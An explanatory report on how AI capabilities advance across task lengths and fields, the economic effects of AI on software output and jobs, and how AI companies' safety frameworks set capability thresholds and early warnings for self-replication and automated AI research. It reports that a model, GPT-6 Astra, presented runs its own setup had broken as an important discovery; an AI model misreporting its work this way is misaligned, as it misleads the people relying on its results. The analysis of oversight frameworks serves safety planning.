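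On average, AI models succeed less often on longer software tasks, but length is a poor guide to whether a model will complete any single task. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length separated the tasks it always completed from those it never did.

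Task length is a much less reliable measure of difficulty across fields than within one. In a 2025 comparison, METR found that horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but from different starting points. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model can do ten-hour tasks in one field but only six-minute tasks in another, whether it can do a one-hour task depends on the field. Folding a shirt takes a person less than a minute, so a ranking by length alone would have put it among the first tasks to be automated.

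If horizons grow equally fast in two fields, a difference in level becomes a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the two horizons).

If all fields share a doubling time of 3.6 months, a field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than the leading field's is about two years behind, and one whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter is about three years behind. The order in which fields reach a given task length would then be predictable, but predicting it would require measuring each field separately, and success in the leading field would not mean that the others had caught up. If the growth rates differ, the delay also changes over time.

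The time horizon and the general factor agree closely. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Their fitted line gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, close to METR's figure. This is good evidence that both measures track something real about how models improve at programming and reasoning. It does little to show that the capability number would predict success at teaching or plumbing, because neither set of tests contains much of that kind of work.

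Even in technical work, AI time horizons can differ greatly between tests and jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, so their lengths reflect how long a newcomer would need. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the projections from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, so the gap includes any error in that conversion, but such an error alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

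### Crashing waves and rising tides

How steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer matters as much as its horizon. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast two possibilities in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. If the curve is steep, a model nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones. As models improve, they soon master tasks that were just beyond their reach, like a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, models have a moderate chance at tasks of every length, and these chances all rise slowly as models improve, like a tide.

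The researchers tested which shape fits ordinary work using tasks from the O\*NET database of occupations. They kept tasks that were at least partly text and that a language model might speed up by 10% or more. They produced about 12,000 concrete examples from 6,648 such tasks, and 41 models wrote answers to them. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without changes.

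Overall, 60% of the answers passed. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. A task that took people ten times as long was only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to get an acceptable answer. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same calculation to METR's data, they found a decline four times as steep.

The next table shows how the curves drawn from their two slopes change when the time horizon grows from one hour to ten.

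| Human time for the task | Steep curve, 1-hour horizon | Steep curve, 10-hour horizon | Flat curve, 1-hour horizon | Flat curve, 10-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 75% | 90% | 57% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 75% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 10% | 25% | 37% | 43% |

The same tenfold growth in the horizon raises success on one-hour tasks by 25 percentage points on the steep curve and by only seven on the flat one. Mertens and colleagues found that horizons for job tasks doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 3.6. But on such a flat curve, even a small improvement moves the 50% point a long way, so they prefer to report success rates. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025, which is fast but far too gradual to count as a wave.

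The idea of a last task makes some sense if the curve is steep, because models learn to do the longest tasks last, and a model that can do them can almost certainly do the short ones. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of 100-hour tasks. Its success rate on one-hour tasks would be 99% on the steep curve but 94% on the flat curve, so on the flat curve it would still fail about one short task in 16. With a flat curve, no group of tasks becomes achievable long after the others, and watching the longest ones gives a forecaster almost no extra warning.

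Under a rising tide, the order in which tasks become automatable depends on how much failure an employer can tolerate. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, the success rate takes about five years to rise from 60% to 90%, and nearly seven more to reach 99%. Two tasks that are equally hard for a model could therefore become automatable years apart if someone checks the results of one and mistakes in the other are dangerous. The need for high reliability delayed self-driving cars in the same way. The researchers project that models will succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, but they call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

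Weaknesses in the study could make the curve look flatter than it is. Each example had to fit in a single prompt, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Workers in computing and mathematics said their examples took an average of 20 hours. The product of 20 hours' work seldom fits in 700 words, so the models may often have produced a plan or summary instead of the finished work. Mertens and colleagues reply that most answers were well below the limit. They also calculated that errors in people's time estimates could explain the difference from METR only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5.

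They suspect the difference comes from the kind of task, since METR's software problems tend to have definite answers. But in their data, the slope for computing and mathematics was −0.29, barely steeper than the −0.27 for all jobs, so the subject alone does not explain the difference. The way the work is set and graded probably matters more, since an automatic test fails a program with one wrong line, while a manager may accept a memo with one weak paragraph.

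The results also differ by field in a way that does not match human training. Acceptance ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. This 19-point gap is nearly as large as the gap between six-minute and five-day tasks. The repair figure covers only written work, such as drawing up a maintenance schedule.

### Whether checkable tasks fall first

If AI doesn't master tasks in order of general difficulty or length, it might master them in order of how easily the answers can be checked, since models can practise against an automatic score. On this view, tasks that depend on judgement will come last.

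Much of the evidence from 2026 fits. METR (2026) found that AI agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary's actions. METR's November tests also included judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

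Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output against the organisation's standards for its staff. In October the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks such as learning a house style from examples.

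Astra showed poor research judgement when it ran a small experiment on other models. It set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. Each step could run without an error message, and Astra had no signal that the result was meaningless.

Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work, and the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. However, Fable 5.1 made simple charts well enough that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

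In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index would not have predicted this gap. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and to stop after their first attempt.

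Still, the rule that checkable tasks fall first is too simple. No computer can mark school history essays with certainty, but models could write ones that earned high grades by 2023, and they matched the best Putnam entrants only in 2025. The 60% acceptance rate in the study by Mertens and colleagues also came from work with no automatic score. Models learned much of this kind of work by imitating human writing. Imitation may bring them to roughly ordinary competence in any field with plenty of written examples, and reliable scoring may then let them go well beyond it.

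Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. So the gap between checkable and open-ended work could be a delay, like the delay between fields with different time horizons. There is less evidence on open-ended work because a computer can grade a thousand programs overnight, while Epoch AI had people grade each piece of work by hand.

AI research includes tasks as different as writing fast code and choosing which questions to study. Some of these tasks may be among the first that models master and others among the last, so it is hard to place AI research as a whole at a single point on a scale of difficulty.

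### Work the tests leave out

None of these measurements covers physical work. METR's tasks take place on a computer, and Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical activities. The benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Most of the tests also leave out work that depends on other people, such as calming an angry customer or persuading a colleague to change a plan.

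Tasks that last for months are missing too. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, by early 2028. Checking that would be very expensive, because timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would take 45,000 hours of skilled labour, or more than 20 years for one person. Even if everyone worked at the same time, the timing would take about three months, and the horizon of the newest models would nearly double again in that period.

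Long projects also differ from short ones in kind. A programmer can run a test after every change, but a scientist who spends six months on a question may learn only near the end that a choice made in the first week was wrong. Even an experienced scientist has done perhaps a few dozen such projects, so there are few examples to train or test a model on.

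## From what AI can do to the work it takes over

By autumn 2026, AI had done most of what the researchers surveyed in 2016 had put last on their list of milestones. Anyone who used mathematics as a marker for general automation should therefore expect it to have arrived or to be close. It is too early to check this in workplaces, because the most important proofs were only weeks or months old at the end of the year. Programming is a better test because companies have had capable coding agents for longer and keep detailed records of what programmers produce.

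### More code, fewer extra products

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

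The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. To estimate AI's share of the increase, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that adopting AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

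The extra pull requests put pressure on reviewers, whose number grew only 1.5-fold while the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

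Turning a pull request into a finished product takes further work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied these later stages using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows estimated output after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

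| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The study also covered four marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps became more common in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not increase.

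Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human effort that each stage requires. Somebody has to decide which changes belong together, check them and judge when a product is ready. If output at one stage rises by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

(*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and human effort. Its estimated value is 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. *θ* is how strongly the next stage's output responds to a small increase in the earlier stage's output. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the supply of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

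Part of the decline in the table may have other causes. AI may write longer code for the same job, and a release may contain more improvements than before. New apps may also be poor or need time to find users, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Their data also omit most software that companies write for their own use. But He and colleagues directly observed a similar shortage of human attention at a single company.

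### Weak links

Economists call a task that limits the whole in this way a weak link. In the model that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use for whole industries, every task is essential, and plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. With an elasticity of 0.5 and ten equally important tasks, a simple version of their formula is

total output = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … + 1/*Y*₁₀),

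where each *Y* is the output of one task. Suppose people produce 10 units of each task, and machines then make some of the tasks unlimited.

| Tasks with unlimited output | Total output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 5 of 10 | 2 |
| 9 of 10 | 10 |
| All 10 | Unlimited |

Automating the first five tasks only doubles output. Once nine are automated, output equals the 10 units of the tenth task that people produce. Output could rise to 100 if the people who used to do the other nine tasks moved to the tenth, giving it ten times as many equally good workers. But people can't always switch so easily, and in the company that He and colleagues studied, the pool of reviewers grew much more slowly than the work.

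In the same way, a dramatic advance in one field can have little effect on the economy. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, gives software as an example. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so an unlimited supply would make the country only about 2% richer. Proving theorems makes up a far smaller share, so AI could master it without visibly affecting economic growth, at least until people found uses for the theorems.

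Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. When AI continued the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reached only 2.5% by 2075. When the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth exploded, but not until around 2060. In both cases automation produced ideas that led to more automation, but the explosion came only after machines had taken over the last weak links. These results are preliminary and depend partly on a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", which was to ask ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated in each year.

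Jones has also made the argument without simulations. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that computers can do matrix calculations at great speed, but people still have to decide which calculation is worth doing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on this work for the forecast in its title. Many people in AI expect much faster growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links.

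In a weak-link model, the last task to be automated matters a great deal because output stays limited until machines can do it. But the model gives no reason to expect this task to be intellectually deep. It could be approving a change to a program or lifting a patient.

### Work that is not worth automating

People might also keep some jobs that machines could do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, imagines a world in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and asks what people would do there. The answer depends on two kinds of work:

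- **Bottleneck work** has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Possible examples are producing energy and advancing science.
- **Supplementary work** can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and Restrepo's own job as an academic economist.

Companies in this model automate a job when an hour of a person's work is worth more than the computing power needed to replace it. In the invented example below, one unit of computing power costs $1.

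| | Computing power to replace one hour | Cost | Value of a person's hour | Automated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion engineer | 300 units | $300 | $500 | Yes |
| Potter | 40 units | $40 | $25 | No |

The engineer's work is harder for a machine, taking more than seven times as much computing power as the potter's, yet the potter's work stays human. As the economy grows, it needs more energy, and an hour of engineering becomes more valuable until it is worth automating, while the value of an hour of pottery stays limited. The engineer could keep working, but for no more than $300 an hour, the price of the machine's work.

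In Restrepo's model, computing power never becomes so cheap that machines take over pottery too, because each extra unit can always do something useful elsewhere, which keeps its price from falling to zero. A better program that could replace the potter with 20 units would change the result, but Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually end.

The last job that people do could therefore be quite easy. A forecaster could learn nothing about the limits of AI from its survival, since machines could have done it all along. HLMI, as the AI Impacts surveys define it, would also never arrive, because the potter would always be cheaper than a machine.

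No one knows how much work would stay human for this reason. Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, but the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents it as a prediction. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) agree that automation can be possible but unprofitable for a long time. They cite an estimate that, for jobs computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they doubt that computing power will keep growing as Restrepo assumes.

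### Employment in 2026

Call centres are one of the first places to look for lost jobs, because the work consists of holding conversations and using a computer. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the world's call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009.

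The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots. Revelio Labs also compares call-centre employment in middle-income countries with other office and administrative work. The two used to move together, but after the release of ChatGPT, call-centre employment stalled or fell while the other jobs continued to grow. This makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out causes specific to call centres, such as customers switching to websites and apps.

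Individual countries show how hard it is to identify the cause. Jamaica lost about a third of its outsourcing jobs in two years, but according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the industry's new president blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) found that outsourcing revenue in the Philippines was still rising while job growth slowed, which could mean that AI was helping each worker do more.

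AI could even create call-centre jobs in some countries. Fortune (2026) reported in May that offshore call centres were still adding workers. The economist Emma Harrington suggested that better translation makes it easier for companies to hire people abroad. AI could then reduce jobs in one country and increase them in another, and the worldwide total would show only the difference.

White-collar employment in the United States has weakened as well. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar jobs had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million. The shortfall came from companies not hiring people, so it would not appear in layoff counts.

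The report names AI as a possible cause. But the decline began in spring 2023, when AI could do far less office work than in 2026. Companies may also have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. A stronger test would compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times, as He and colleagues did with developers.

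Unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is clear evidence that companies had not replaced most American workers, but poor evidence about smaller effects. The American labour force has roughly 170 million people, so even if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs had left one person unemployed, the rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. The actual rise would be smaller still, because many of those people will have found other work and the rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking.

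### Is the signal early or wrong?

By the end of 2026, AI had acquired abilities that were supposed to arrive late, but general automation had not followed. A defender of the marker can reply that the argument was only about what is feasible, and that employment figures lag because companies are slow to adopt what machines can already do. On this reading, the marker correctly signaled that general automation was feasible before it happened.

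Information technology is a precedent. Companies invested heavily in it from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only after they had reorganised their work and trained their staff. He and colleagues see the same pattern in their study. Output barely changed when the company announced its target, rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI, and rose further as developers used it more. The company also found a way around its shortage of reviewers within months. MIT Sloan reports that the GitHub study's researchers likewise expect better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks they found.

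But slow adoption cannot be the whole explanation. In Hong's November test, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Epoch AI was eager to automate the work and no regulation prevented it, so the models lacked the ability. For the rest of the economy, several kinds of evidence could help to distinguish slow adoption from a lack of ability.

If releases lag behind commits only because companies are slow to reorganise, companies should keep getting more out of the same model as they adapt, and releases should start to catch up. If the human steps require abilities that the model lacks, the gains should level off until a better model comes out. The data from the company with 802 developers could not settle this, because the developers kept receiving new models while they were still learning to use AI, and too few of their colleagues worked without AI to allow a precise comparison.

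**Companies without old habits.** A new company can organise its work around AI from the start. If old habits are the main obstacle to using AI well, new companies should need far fewer people than established ones for the same output. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This fits the slow-adoption explanation, but older code may also be harder for AI to work with.

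If a machine would do a job equally well for less, including the cost of checking its work, a company that still uses people is slow to adopt. If the machine costs more, people may keep the job for the reason Restrepo gives. Restrepo also describes a middle case, in which companies want to automate a job but have to wait for more computing power. Jobs should then disappear gradually as new data centres open, starting with those that take the least computing power to automate.

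Call centres would be a good place to apply these tests. The LessWrong post *Where will call center workers go* estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person handles it and would cost pennies with AI, so companies have a strong reason to switch. According to the post, most had not switched because the technology was not ready, and a few well-known companies that dismissed their staff soon hired people again. If AI could resolve whole calls as well as people in a fair trial, and employment still fell by only about 2% a year, slow adoption would explain the gradual decline better than a lack of ability. More rehiring after failed attempts would suggest that AI still could not do the work.

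## How company safety frameworks depend on the order of capabilities

Most employers can wait to see what AI can do before they reorganise, but AI companies have less time because some abilities would be dangerous as soon as a model had them. AI companies set out their preparations in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

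In a typical framework, the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or further analysis. It ties particular safeguards to each threshold and tests whether its models have reached them. For example, if a model could substantially help someone with a basic science degree build a biological weapon, the company would have to block requests for such help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

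Safeguards take time to build, so a test that detects the dangerous ability itself may come too late. Companies therefore use early warning tests, which measure easier abilities and should show when a model is approaching a threshold.

### Four assumptions

Call the ability that an early warning test measures *W*, and the dangerous ability *D*. A company that relies on such tests makes some or all of these assumptions:

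1. **Warning signs come first.** Machines can do *W* before they can do *D*.
2. **Failing the easier test rules out the harder ability.** Every model that can do *D* can also do *W*, so a model that fails at *W* cannot do *D*.
3. **The gap is long enough.** The time between *W* and *D* covers both the wait for the next test and the work of building safeguards.
4. **AI research leads to the rest.** Once AI can do AI research, other dangerous abilities will follow quickly, so AI research needs its own threshold.

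A small part of the ladder form is the claim that warning signs come first, and that a model that fails at the easier ability also lacks the harder one. This orders only two abilities, so it can be true even if AI ability as a whole follows no single scale.

Ruling out *D* because a model lacks *W* is safest when *W* is a part of *D*. For example, a junior AI researcher spends much of the week on programming tasks that take a few hours each, so a model that cannot do those tasks cannot replace the researcher. If *W* is only something people usually learn before *D*, a model might gain *D* without *W*, just as a pocket calculator can do arithmetic but cannot count apples.

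Company safety frameworks that set a threshold for automated AI research assume that automating it could soon bring other dangers. This is the causal form of the last-job-to-fall argument, used here as a reason for caution. A moderate chance that those dangers would follow within months is reason enough to prepare. But companies can't use the threshold to detect dangers that arrive earlier by another route.

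### From self-replication to AI research

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A program that only played chess was at ASL-1 and needed no safeguards. Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", meaning they could begin to copy themselves to new computers and keep running without human help.

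The early warning test for self-replication was a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to add a feature to a tool for building websites. In another, it had to retrain a small language model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic set the threshold this low because developers can probably raise a 10% success rate a lot without much effort.

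Anthropic mentioned AI research only in a guess about ASL-4, which might include a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". A system that could fully automate science might belong at a higher level. Anthropic therefore expected signs of self-replication first, then powerful help with AI research, then automated science. It said it had focused on "the potential sources of catastrophe we think are most likely to arise first". It also promised to define each level before training models that had reached the level below, which works only if models reach the levels one at a time.

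AI research got its own threshold in version 2.0, in October 2024. Anthropic feared that automated research could advance AI faster than anyone could assess the risks, and thought it might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. Self-replication became a mere checkpoint, because Anthropic no longer thought the skills it had first described were dangerous enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research:

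- **AI R&D-4** meant that a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. It required protection against thieves without a state's resources, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.
- **AI R&D-5** was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and set the threshold at two years of such growth in one, or roughly 1,000-fold. It required protection against theft by states.

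Anthropic did not at first plan to test for either capability. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic considered that "sufficient to rule out" both. Its 2023 tasks were the same length but were meant to detect self-replication.

This inference is sound for the entry-level researcher, because such tasks are part of the job. It is weaker for the acceleration of research as a whole, because thousands of copies of a model that can do only one-hour tasks might speed up research a great deal if people divided the work suitably, even though no copy would pass the checkpoint. A shortage of chips for experiments makes a doubling this way unlikely, but the checkpoint cannot rule it out.

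The checkpoint also stops being useful once models pass it. GPT-5, which came out three months after version 2.2, already had a time horizon of more than two hours. Companies with models at that level then needed harder tests to tell how far those models were from the threshold.

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level in advance, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The promise had assumed that models would reach the thresholds in a set order, but a model might reach a high threshold for AI research while still below a lower one for weapons.

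### Why version 3 dropped much of the structure

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, merged the two AI research thresholds into one. A model reaches the new threshold if it can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which was the criterion for the old AI R&D-5. Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher criterion, along with the written case that AI R&D-4 had required. It also withdrew its commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and changed protection against theft by states into a recommendation to the whole industry.

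One reason Anthropic (2026) gave in a separate announcement was that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

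Here the assumption that the gap is long enough failed. The early warning test gave a warning before anyone was sure of the danger, but the direct test that should have followed took longer than building the company's next model. The AI research threshold is open to similar doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold that the company did not think they had crossed.

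Another reason was that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave a company a motive to find that its models fell short of a high threshold, because declaring the threshold crossed would have required it to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. They were at first rather negative about the new version, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that nobody would follow. They also point out that the pause commitment had always included an exception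 that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

The pause made the assumptions about order depend less on the length of the gap. A company that stops training when the warning goes off can take as long as it likes to prepare, but if it keeps training, it has to be ready before its models reach the dangerous capability.

In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the AI research threshold again. The threshold is met if models can replace Anthropic's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

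Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July and changed what "twice as fast" means. Suppose AI abilities once improved by 10 points a year without help from AI, would now improve by only 6 without it, and in fact improve by 12. Under version 3.1, this counted as doubling the pace, because 12 is twice 6. Under version 3.4, the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace that people achieved without much help from AI, which in this example means 20 points a year. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas progress may stay steady if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as the newest.

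The new definition relies less on a series of increasingly hard tests, because it refers to the event that Anthropic is worried about. But a doubled pace is visible only after it has lasted for a while. Anthropic therefore counts a doubling that it can "observe or expect", which lets a forecast replace an early warning test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models.

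Version 3.4 also gives three reasons for putting AI research ahead of research on energy, robotics or weapons. AI is probably better suited to AI research than to those fields, progress in AI research is easier to assess, and faster AI progress could make every other threat on Anthropic's list "develop very quickly". The third reason is the causal form of the argument. The first two are practical, and relying on them is risky because tests of AI research might miss a model that transformed weapons research first.

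### Other companies and the European Union

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a leading indicator and the sustained speedup a lagging one, so it accepts that the clearest evidence will come last.

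OpenAI began rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September it was still applying the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

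Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its September 2025 framework has one for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. For each early warning test, the framework sets an alert level at the point where a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind links the warning to the testing schedule more explicitly than the other companies compared here.

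The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is among the capabilities that companies should consider as a source of risk, but it isn't one of the four. Companies define their own risk tiers, allow for a safety margin, and estimate when they will pass the next tier. The Code therefore lets each company make its own prediction of the order in which capabilities will arrive, and requires the company to write it down.

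| Framework | AI research threshold | Early warning | Order assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Only a guess: weights that would greatly help a hostile developer | Half of a set of 2–8 hour tasks | Signs of self-replication before major help with AI research |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Replacing an entry-level researcher, then doubling the pace of progress | A wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks | Software tasks, then a junior researcher's job, then much faster progress |
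| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | No fixed test, but forecasts count | Faster AI research before the dangers it would speed up |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An excellent assistant for every researcher, then full automation | Automated tests that stand in for the threshold | A useful assistant before an independent researcher |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster AI progress; replacing any AI research team | Tests with an alert level below the threshold | A measurable approach to each level |
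| EU Code, July 2025 | None of its own | Tests and margins that each company chooses | Whatever each company forecasts |

In their frameworks, the companies all expect AI to help researchers before it replaces them. This part of the order will probably hold, because replacing researchers requires every capability that helping them does, and more. The time between the two is far less certain.

### How wide a safety margin has to be

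If an ability doubles every *T* months and a company tests for it every *I* months, the ability can grow between two tests by a factor of

2^(*I*/*T*).

METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in late 2026. With tests every six months, the factor is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

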